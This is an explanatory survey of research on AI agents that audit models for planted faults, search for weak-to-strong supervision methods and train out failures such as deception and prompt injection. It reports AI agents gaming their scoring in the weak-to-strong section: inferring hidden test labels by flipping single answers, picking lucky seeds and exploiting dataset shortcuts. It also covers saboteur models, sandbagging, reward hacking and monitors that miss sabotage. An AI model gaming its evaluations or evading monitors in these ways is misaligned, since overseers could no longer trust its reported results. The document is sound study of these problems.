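Anthropic published the record of a 781-turn winning run. The investigator opened a notes file, greeted the model and asked it about ordinary subjects. By turn 30, it had decided that reward training had given the model a commercial bias. This bias would explain why the model promoted bottled water over tap water, but not why it added atomic numbers to the names of chemical elements.

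At turn 126, the agent searched the training data for the odd behaviours. It got more than 175 matches and came across the invented Oxford study. Six turns later, its new explanation was that the model had learned these behaviours from fictional research about biases in reward models.

This was enough to win, because the agent was scored on whether it had discovered that the model knew about such biases. But the agent carried on for another 650 turns. It noticed odd behaviour in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and decided that research on reward models couldn't explain it. It concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the training data contained coordinated falsehoods about nearly every field of knowledge. The final report lists 139 behaviours, although the invented study had only 52 biases. The report still names the study, but its explanation of the root cause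 leaves out that the model is trying to please reward models, and is further from the truth than the agent's explanation at turn 132.

### Whether better tools make better auditors

AuditBench, the collection of 56 model organisms, allows the same kind of test on many hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and gave it ordinary chat access plus one extra tool at a time. They ran the agent 16 times with each tool on each model organism. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

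| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of an audit by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue a passage of plain text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling lets the agent supply the start of the model's reply. None of these tools helped until a second model took over writing varied inputs and running them all. Without that second model, agents never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. Sheshadri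 and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent a better auditor.

User sampling with a helper worked very well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When one of these models wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confessing.

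Agents failed to discover that one model hard-codes answers to programming tests, even though they had a strong clue. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents followed up with general puzzles and coding questions but didn't check whether the model would fake a solution to an impossible problem.

Some tools made the agents perform worse. Compared with investigators that had only chat, those that read summaries from Petri, an open-source auditing agent, questioned the model about a third as often. Half of the investigators that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agents to follow false leads.

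Agents' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. For the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

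A newer tool did help on the original game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct each activation from its description alone. Better reconstructions earned higher rewards. An investigator running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 might get the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the target's activations in which this appeared as a known bias of reward models.

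Agents with this tool could win without the training data, which had been crucial in earlier rounds. The tool did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases, but it helped them see what the biases had in common. Sparse autoencoders did not help. In the 2025 study, they had helped only when researchers trained them on data that included the invented documents, so they may have mainly been an indirect way to search those documents.

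Agents did better when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, than when they could search all the training data. With all of it available, they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the earlier grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing.

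### Evidence lost in the summary

Anthropic's researchers also tested the audit they run before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to classify all five and classified them all correctly.

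On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs, although it had recorded clear sabotage by all of them. One of the two it missed had stated a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its reasoning. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts were nearly always correct, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. All five models misbehaved erratically in other ways, and the sabotage didn't stand out in the average scores. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

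Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded on its own if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the Claude models that Anthropic releases. However, they had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and saboteurs that did hide it would leave fewer striking transcripts for a person to find.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The game suits automated entrants because the organisers know the answer. A model can grade each report against that answer, and researchers can repeat the game until they have enough runs to compare two tools. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues for developing the field this way. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare with old ones by a score. The game does have this limitation, because it rewards agents only for finding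 faults that somebody thought to plant.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of what a model represents, whereas a fault that emerged from ordinary training might be more diffuse. The agents' record on real models is mixed. The red-teaming agent found behaviours that Anthropic described in its published assessment of Claude 4, such as expressing spiritual bliss in long conversations between two copies of the model. According to Maxim AI, the investigator found ways to get harmful content out of Claude Opus 4, but missed subtler problems in the same assessment, including blackmail. Marks and colleagues also developed the investigator on the game they used to test it, so its success rates there may overstate its ability.

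Some models barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and the researchers were confident that its rate was at least 20 percentage points above that of the original Qwen. Only seven passed. An agent that finds nothing unusual in one of the other six loses the game, even if its report is fair. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama.

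Other planted faults are hard for even people to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had human auditors look for models that were hiding their abilities, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. Training such a model on a single correct demonstration consistently restored its full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly flag some of them.

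A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being audited. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. Its conversations were then judged more realistic in 32.8 percent of comparisons, up from 4.6 percent, but the rate of reward hacking Petri found did not change significantly. Unrealistic conversations had apparently not suppressed much reward hacking in the models they tested.

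Publishing the game also creates a problem for automated entrants, because a later model trained on the original paper could recognise the planted goal without investigating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the paper.

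## Nine Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises a study, published in April, in which nine agents spent five days looking for a better way to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The agents had to invent a method, whereas an auditing agent succeeds by finding a planted fault. They scored far above the study's human researchers, but they also gamed the scoring in ways that none of those researchers had predicted.

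### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which reply is better, which works as long as people can tell. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether the code is safe or does what the user asked. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisors and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A larger model then trains on those labels.

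The student may not do better than its teacher, since a student that copied the labels perfectly would copy the mistakes too. Researchers hope that the larger student model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its original training and needs the labels mainly to work out which task to do.

The researchers measure three accuracies: the weak teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling, which is what the same strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

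PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right on 60 percent of test questions and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student with a PGR of 0.23 is then right on 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6 percent, and a student with a PGR of 0.97 is right on 79.4 percent. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. With a gap of 20 points, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so a small change in accuracy can look large when reported as PGR.

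Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had GPT-4 learn from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 percent when they added a training term that rewarded it for trusting its own confident predictions. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. The Claude agents worked on a task of this harder kind.

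### The experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion that had not yet been trained for chat. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. In the main task, a model read two chat replies and predicted which one people would prefer. Part of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and part from two others.

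The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with tools for training models and the code for the researchers' baseline methods. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and uploaded code to shared storage. The researchers kept both outside the sandboxes so an agent couldn't delete them by accident.

The sandboxes contained no correct labels. An agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on the number of submissions.

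For the human baseline, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third relied on the student's own untrained judgements, and a fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

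The test data that Wen and colleagues call held out was only partly hidden from the agents. They never saw the correct labels, but they saw their scores on the test questions whenever they asked. The 0.97 is therefore more like a score on a public leaderboard than a result on a final hidden test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, meaning data used to choose between versions of a method.

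### A truth probe built by agents

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. The highest-scoring of the five, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to build a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS for yes-no questions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded a model's activations for both versions. The probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true.

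Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Its training only pushes it to be consistent, so that the two probabilities add up to 1, and confident, so that they don't both settle at 0.5. If p₁ is the probability for "yes" and p₂ the probability for "no", training minimises the average of

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is worse. Swapping the first pair to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives 0.05, so the probe can separate the answers into two groups without indicating which group is true.

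The agents adapted CCS to pairs of chat replies by showing the strong model each pair in both orders. Their program then works as follows:

1. It trains a CCS probe on the activations at every layer of the strong model and keeps the probe with the lowest loss.
2. It chooses the probe's sign so that the probe agrees with the weak teacher on most examples.
3. It gives every training example a weight. If the probe and the teacher prefer the same reply, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the weight is a small fraction of the lower confidence.
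4. It draws a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often, and trains the strong model on it once, using the teacher's labels.
5. It makes small random changes to the model's LoRA adapter, tries the same changes in the opposite direction, and scores both versions on 200 training examples without using any labels. It moves the adapter towards the better version and repeats.
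6. It runs all of this with 16 random seeds, discards the most extreme predictions for each test question, and averages the rest.

The search in step 5 is an evolution strategy. Ordinary training calculates how each parameter should change, whereas an evolution strategy only needs a score for each version it tries. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching over billions of parameters this way, but the agents searched only the adapter's parameters.

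The score again rewards consistency and confidence. Let p be the probability the model gives to the first reply in a pair, and q the probability it gives to whichever reply comes first after the order is reversed. The score for that pair is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 favours the same reply both times and gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that favours whichever reply comes first, with p = q = 0.9, gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

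This score doesn't measure the quality of a reply, so a model that always picked the longer reply with full confidence would get a perfect 1. CCS has the same weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective as well as truth does. They also showed this in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Probes that had previously separated positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the text instead mentioned the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned her opinion of the film.

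In the agents' method, only the teacher's labels connect the probe to the quality of the replies. The labels determine the probe's sign, meaning which direction counts as better, and the method uses them to give less weight to examples where the probe and the teacher disagree. EleutherAI's probes had nothing to determine their sign on new kinds of lie. Even a poor teacher can determine the sign if it is right more than half the time. But the method could still end up measuring length or tone instead of quality if these correlated with the teacher's labels.

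### Correcting an unreliable teacher

Another method, EM Posterior, reached 0.78. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to judge which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It assumes the teacher is often wrong and estimates the probability of an error on each example. This estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, on how confident and consistent the strong model's judgments are, and on whether the teacher and the strong model agree. The method then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's judgments into a corrected label.

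Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better, and the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time. If the teacher chooses A, the probability that A is better rises to 78 percent. If the teacher chooses B, it falls only to 61 percent, so the program changes the teacher's label to A. If the strong model starts at 52 percent instead, the teacher's choice of B lowers the probability to 42 percent, and the label stays as B. The strong model can therefore correct many labels only if its initial probabilities are often far from 50 percent.

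The program trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats this cycle once.

Some of the other methods were simpler. One trained the student on the half of the data the teacher was most confident about, then on all the data at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68. The researchers' own baselines had also included training on confident labels, but none passed 0.23. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from trying many variations on familiar ideas.

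Wen and colleagues describe one method, Overlap Density, as alien, though they could still understand it. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar examples internally, and it reached 0.75. The researchers report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

### Starting points and workflows

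The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One prompt suggested interpretability tools, and another suggested reweighting the training data. For comparison, they ran a second team of nine agents without these directions. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, although Anthropic puts it at almost triple the human baseline.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions kept exploring a wider range. However, the comparison covers only one team of each kind, and the nine agents on each team shared findings, so they don't count as independent trials. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen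 and Kirchner, 2026) later found no correlation between the breadth of agents' ideas and their progress on ten other problems.

The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. In development runs, the researchers told them to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train fully, and analyse. Agents that followed it rushed from an untested assumption to a full experiment. Without the sequence, agents tended to start with a quick test of the assumption and ran full training only if it held.

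The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but failed, and they too clustered around self-training. An agent working from a vague direction, by contrast, could change course after an early bad result.

Wen and colleagues also argue against choosing the next idea by score alone, the method some automated search programs use. If training becomes unstable and the score collapses, such a program may abandon the whole idea. An agent that reads the training logs can find the cause, change a setting and rerun the experiment. Copying all findings into every sandbox worked best for sharing them, since an agent could then come across results it wouldn't have known to search for. These lessons about workflow and sharing come from development logs, and the researchers did not test them at full scale.

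The agents' methods became more complicated early on, as measured by code length and Claude's ratings. Later, the PGR continued to rise while complexity stayed about the same. Agents often removed components one at a time to see which mattered, and this probably helped.

### Four ways of gaming the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game. In the code task, where a model has to judge whether a program is correct, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level. They also collected programs from many language models so that a single model's style wouldn't reveal the answer.

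The agents found shortcuts in the data anyway. In the maths task, where a model judges proposed answers to a problem, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In the code task, the researchers had included programs from different models to hide one clue, but this variety let agents group the programs by the model that had written them and work out which groups contained more correct programs.

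Another hack was to pick lucky seeds. Training runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models, so an agent could train many, submit them all and keep the one with the highest test score. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation of models, then picked the luckiest of those, and so on. If seeds typically moved accuracy by half a point, the best of 100 would tend to be about 1.25 points above average. With a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, choosing it would add about 0.06 to the PGR in a single round.

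Agents also inferred test labels from changes in the score. An agent would change one answer, leave the rest unchanged, and resubmit. If the PGR rose, the new answer was correct. Agents estimated which five answers they were least sure of, then used this method to get the correct labels for them. On a test of 1,000 questions with the same gap of 20 points, one more correct answer would raise the PGR by 0.005, which an agent could see if the scorer reported enough digits.

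In the fourth hack, agents asked to predict whether a program was correct wrote tests, ran the program and took the answer from the results. This bypassed both the teacher and the student.

Running a program is normally a good way to check it, and choosing the most common answer is often sensible, but inferring labels from the scorer has no legitimate use. The first two count as hacks here because the experiment stands in for a future when people can't check answers independently. An agent that uses either one solves the maths or code task without learning anything about weak supervision.

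Wen and colleagues tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Anyone who reads the code can see when it runs a test program or repeatedly flips one answer, but seed-picking is harder to distinguish from ordinary hill-climbing because the agents used the same scores to help choose between all their ideas.

The maths and code shortcuts could not have inflated the 0.97, because the researchers used only the chat task for hill-climbing. Lucky seeds and inferred labels are more relevant concerns. In the example with a 60 percent teacher, going from 0.23 to 0.97 requires 14.8 more points of accuracy, far more than one round of seed-picking would add. Luck could explain part of the last few hundredths of the score, and repeated rounds of seed-picking could explain somewhat more.

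### Why submission caps barely helped

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. By contrast, Kaggle also caps submissions, and its contests have had little trouble with over-tuning.

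This is less surprising given how few submissions an agent needs. It can learn five labels with about six submissions: one for the original answers and one for each change. It can prepare a shortcut, such as choosing the most common answer, in its sandbox and confirm it with a single submission. It can also run test programs without submitting anything until it has all the answers.

Seed-picking requires many scores, but cutting the submissions from 100 to ten would still leave about three fifths of the gain from luck.

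With a limit of ten submissions, an agent that used six to work out five labels would have four left to test its research. The same limit would hurt an honest agent, which would have to judge nearly all its experiments without a score. Aletheia's Quest had a much looser limit of nearly 1,500 submissions per team over the month, but its entrants submitted detectors rather than answers, so they couldn't simply change one answer and resubmit. Rules about what entrants submit and what the scorer returns may do more against automated entrants than a cap on submissions.

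### How far the methods travelled

Wen and colleagues concluded that agents' ideas need testing on entirely separate datasets. They applied two methods from the chat task to maths and code, adjusting settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves.

The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the best human-tuned baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code than for maths. That description fits EM Posterior, though Wen and colleagues don't name the method at this point.

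These results are better evidence than the 0.97 score. A lucky seed or a few labels stolen from the chat test would not help on a maths dataset. The agents also could not have built in a maths shortcut, because they developed the methods on chat replies.

Harder questions from the same field are a weaker check. The researchers had built test sets of this kind from competition maths problems and more difficult programming problems. Ideas that exploited patterns in the datasets did well on these too, presumably because the patterns still held. For instance, the most common answer to a difficult maths problem may still usually be right.

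The researchers then tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's judgements of which reply was better were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52 percent case above. The researchers had asked the model to answer with a single letter, A or B. They suspect that they elicited its judgements poorly and that letting it reason first might have worked better, but they did not test this.

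The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports this result as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues, however, identify it as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the truth-probe method's 0.93. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents' best ideas work on production models, but it does support the researchers' warning that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

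### The comparison with people

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 and the two researchers reached 0.23, but their tasks differed. The researchers tuned four published methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and were free to invent their own.

The agents also worked far more hours than the people. Wen and colleagues give the human effort in days; at eight hours a day, two people would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. A forum post, *Takes on automating alignment*, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run the same number of experiments. This may well be right, given how much the simple two-stage training schedule achieved. But a major reason to use agents is that they can run hundreds of experiments cheaply. The study is good evidence that $18,000 of agent time can get much further on a problem than two people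 can in a week, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per experiment.

The human baseline does not seem unusually weak. Most of the baseline methods had a PGR of around 0.2, similar to the 10 to 20 percent that the OpenAI researchers recovered on a similar task in 2023. Still, two people are a very small sample, and both co-wrote the study. Chen and colleagues later compared agents with 28 experienced researchers, though those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

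The problem also favoured the agents. Anthropic calls it "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. Calculating that score requires correct labels, both to mark the student's answers and to train the strong model that sets the ceiling. Nobody would have those labels in the situation the experiment is meant to represent, where people supervise a model whose work they can't judge.

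Burns and colleagues faced a small version of this problem at OpenAI. They could improve a student by stopping its training when its accuracy on correct labels peaked, which added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on chat preferences. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. They also admitted to checking their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The Claude agents consulted correct labels, through the scorer, throughout an 800-hour search. The search needed those labels, but the finished methods can train a student without them, which is why they could be useful elsewhere.

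The experiment may also be too easy because the strong model's original training data included a great deal of human writing, with many examples of human-level judgement. Burns and colleagues point out that this may make a model's knowledge artificially easy to bring out. Knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to bring out because nobody would have written it down.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, places the study at an early stage of automation. At this stage, agents improve a score, while people choose the score and judge whether the result will hold outside the experiment. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The agents' task of raising a PGR was crisp. They did not have to do the fuzzy task of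 deciding what a high PGR on Qwen models implies for a much more capable system.

Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong methods will eventually help with fuzzy tasks too. If a method worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no automatic score, with people as the weak teachers. Bowkis and colleagues see this kind of generalisation as one of the two leading candidates for training agents on such tasks. But developers couldn't measure an agent's performance on those tasks directly, so they would have to predict whether the training had worked.

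## Agents and 28 researchers on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested Claude agents on a problem closer to everyday safety work than weak-to-strong supervision. The agents trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, including lying, flattering users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas, but the agents could make about 150 attempts at each problem and learn from every score, while the researchers never saw a result.

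### Ten failures and one score

Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. The researchers matched each failure with a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had a lot of room for improvement. The table gives the highest score each team reached.

| Failure | Behaviour to train out | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
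| Deception | Saying under pressure what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
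| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each failure has three to five scored benchmarks, on which a perfect result is 1. For each benchmark, the scorer calculates

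gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model).

For example, RAGTruth tests whether a model's answers are supported by a source document. The untrained model scored 0.577, so a rise to about 0.79 would close half of the gap. The formula resembles PGR, except that it measures the gap to a perfect score, which a small model may not be able to reach.

The scorer then combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean: it multiplies the results and takes the root that matches their number. An entry that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gets

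∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1) = ∛0.04 ≈ 0.34,

although the ordinary average is 0.47. The weakest benchmark has the most influence. Closing another 0.1 of the gap there would raise the score to 0.43, while the same gain on the strongest would raise it only to 0.36. If the entry made no progress at all on the third benchmark, the product would be zero, and so would the score. An entry that makes the model worse on any benchmark also gets zero.

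This rule is meant to stop agents from finding tricks that suit only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested this risk by scoring one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but on the two others it closed 2.0 percent of the gap and widened it by 11.9 percent, respectively. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also achieved almost no average improvement on the others.

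The deception score has less of this protection than it seems to, because its three benchmarks are all parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

### What the capability check misses

Safety training can damage a model's other abilities, so the evaluator also gives each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. An entry fails if, on any of the three tests, the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's.

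The intervals are wide because there are so few questions. If a model gets 70 percent of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, and the interval extends about 6.4 points either way. The two models' intervals therefore overlap unless the drop exceeds about 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that it can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

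Instruction following did suffer, with IFEval scores falling for all ten reported methods and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, including the deception method. Chen and colleagues point out that each of these drops is within the limits of the check, which requires the two intervals to separate. That is stricter than the usual test for a difference, which would detect a drop of about eight or nine points here, so the five larger drops are probably real. Scores on the other tests held up better. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight methods and GSM8K scores for seven, though the reward-hacking method lowered GSM8K scores by 10 points.

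### One entry, from literature review to forum

A run started with four "librarian" agents, which searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. In the deception run, one would have covered general safety training, a second methods against deception, a third the causes and measurement of deception, and a fourth recent related work. Each entry explained how to reproduce a method. The five research agents could read the survey and add to it throughout the run.

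They also received a briefing that described the failure, named the scored benchmarks, gave the untrained model's results and set out the rules. It contained no test questions and did not identify the held-out benchmark. Before each attempt, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few ideas.

The agent behind the winning deception method observed that Gemma-2-2B correctly answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, but may give the wrong answer if a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or asks it to continue a document that puts the capital in Sydney. The agent therefore proposed training Gemma to give its neutral answer in these situations too.

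Gemma might have learned to contradict anything a user added, so the agent built matched pairs of examples. In one example, a passage makes a false claim, and Gemma learns to correct it before giving the right answer. In the other, the passage is identical except that the claim is true, and Gemma learns to accept it and continue. A model that always objected would get the second example wrong. Other examples added harmless formatting instructions, which Gemma had to obey. The training set had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Gemma wrote the answers itself, except for fixed phrases such as the opening words of a correction.

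The agent wrote all this up as a short paper, with a motivation, related work, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze the paper before training began, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the outcome. This makes the account of each attempt more honest, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck in picking a winner from 163 attempts. A complete description can also be hard to read. This paper's title, for example, describes "a truth-value-gated consistency adapter for pressure-invariant honesty".

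A monitor running on Opus 4.8 then read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, training answers written by the agent, or data from a larger model. Without the last two rules, an agent could have trained Gemma to imitate Claude. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two didn't match or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the experiment. Any edit to the code after approval required another check.

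The approved program had about 30 minutes to train Gemma on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate evaluator tested the trained model and returned only its scores and the result of the capability check. The held-out data was stored under an operating-system account that the agents couldn't read. Because the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, they couldn't work out labels by changing one answer at a time, as the agents in the weak-to-strong study had done.

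Finally, the agent posted its result and a copy of its code on a forum, where the other four agents could build on them. It began its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file recording what it had already tried. The forum and the survey both seemed to help in sycophancy runs. Without the forum, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. In runs without internet access, the best score was 29.4 percent with the survey and 20.7 percent without it. But there was only one run of each kind, and scores from repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these differences.

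### Results beyond the scored benchmarks

On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Some of these benchmarks were more independent than others. The one for deception, DeceptionBench, was a separate collection with different incentives to deceive. The one for power seeking consisted of other games from a collection the agents had been working on, and the one for privacy was another part of a scored benchmark.

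For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and ran its program on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted. They moved the deception method from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion-parameter one. The power-seeking method worked on a model from a different family, Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama, which suggests that it didn't depend on peculiarities of the original model. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

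The researchers had used the held-out scores to choose the methods, so they relied on Petri for an independent test. Petri's auditor, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented new situations and talked to each model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on nearly every failure and conversation length.

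Deception fell much less than the leaderboard suggested. The team had closed 82 percent of the gap on MASK, but in three-turn conversations Gemma's score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28 percent of the way to the best possible score of 1. The scales aren't equivalent, partly because Petri scores only the worst moment of a conversation, but a model that scores 5.7 still deceives people. The prompt-injection method did far better, lowering the score from 8.7 to 2.1.

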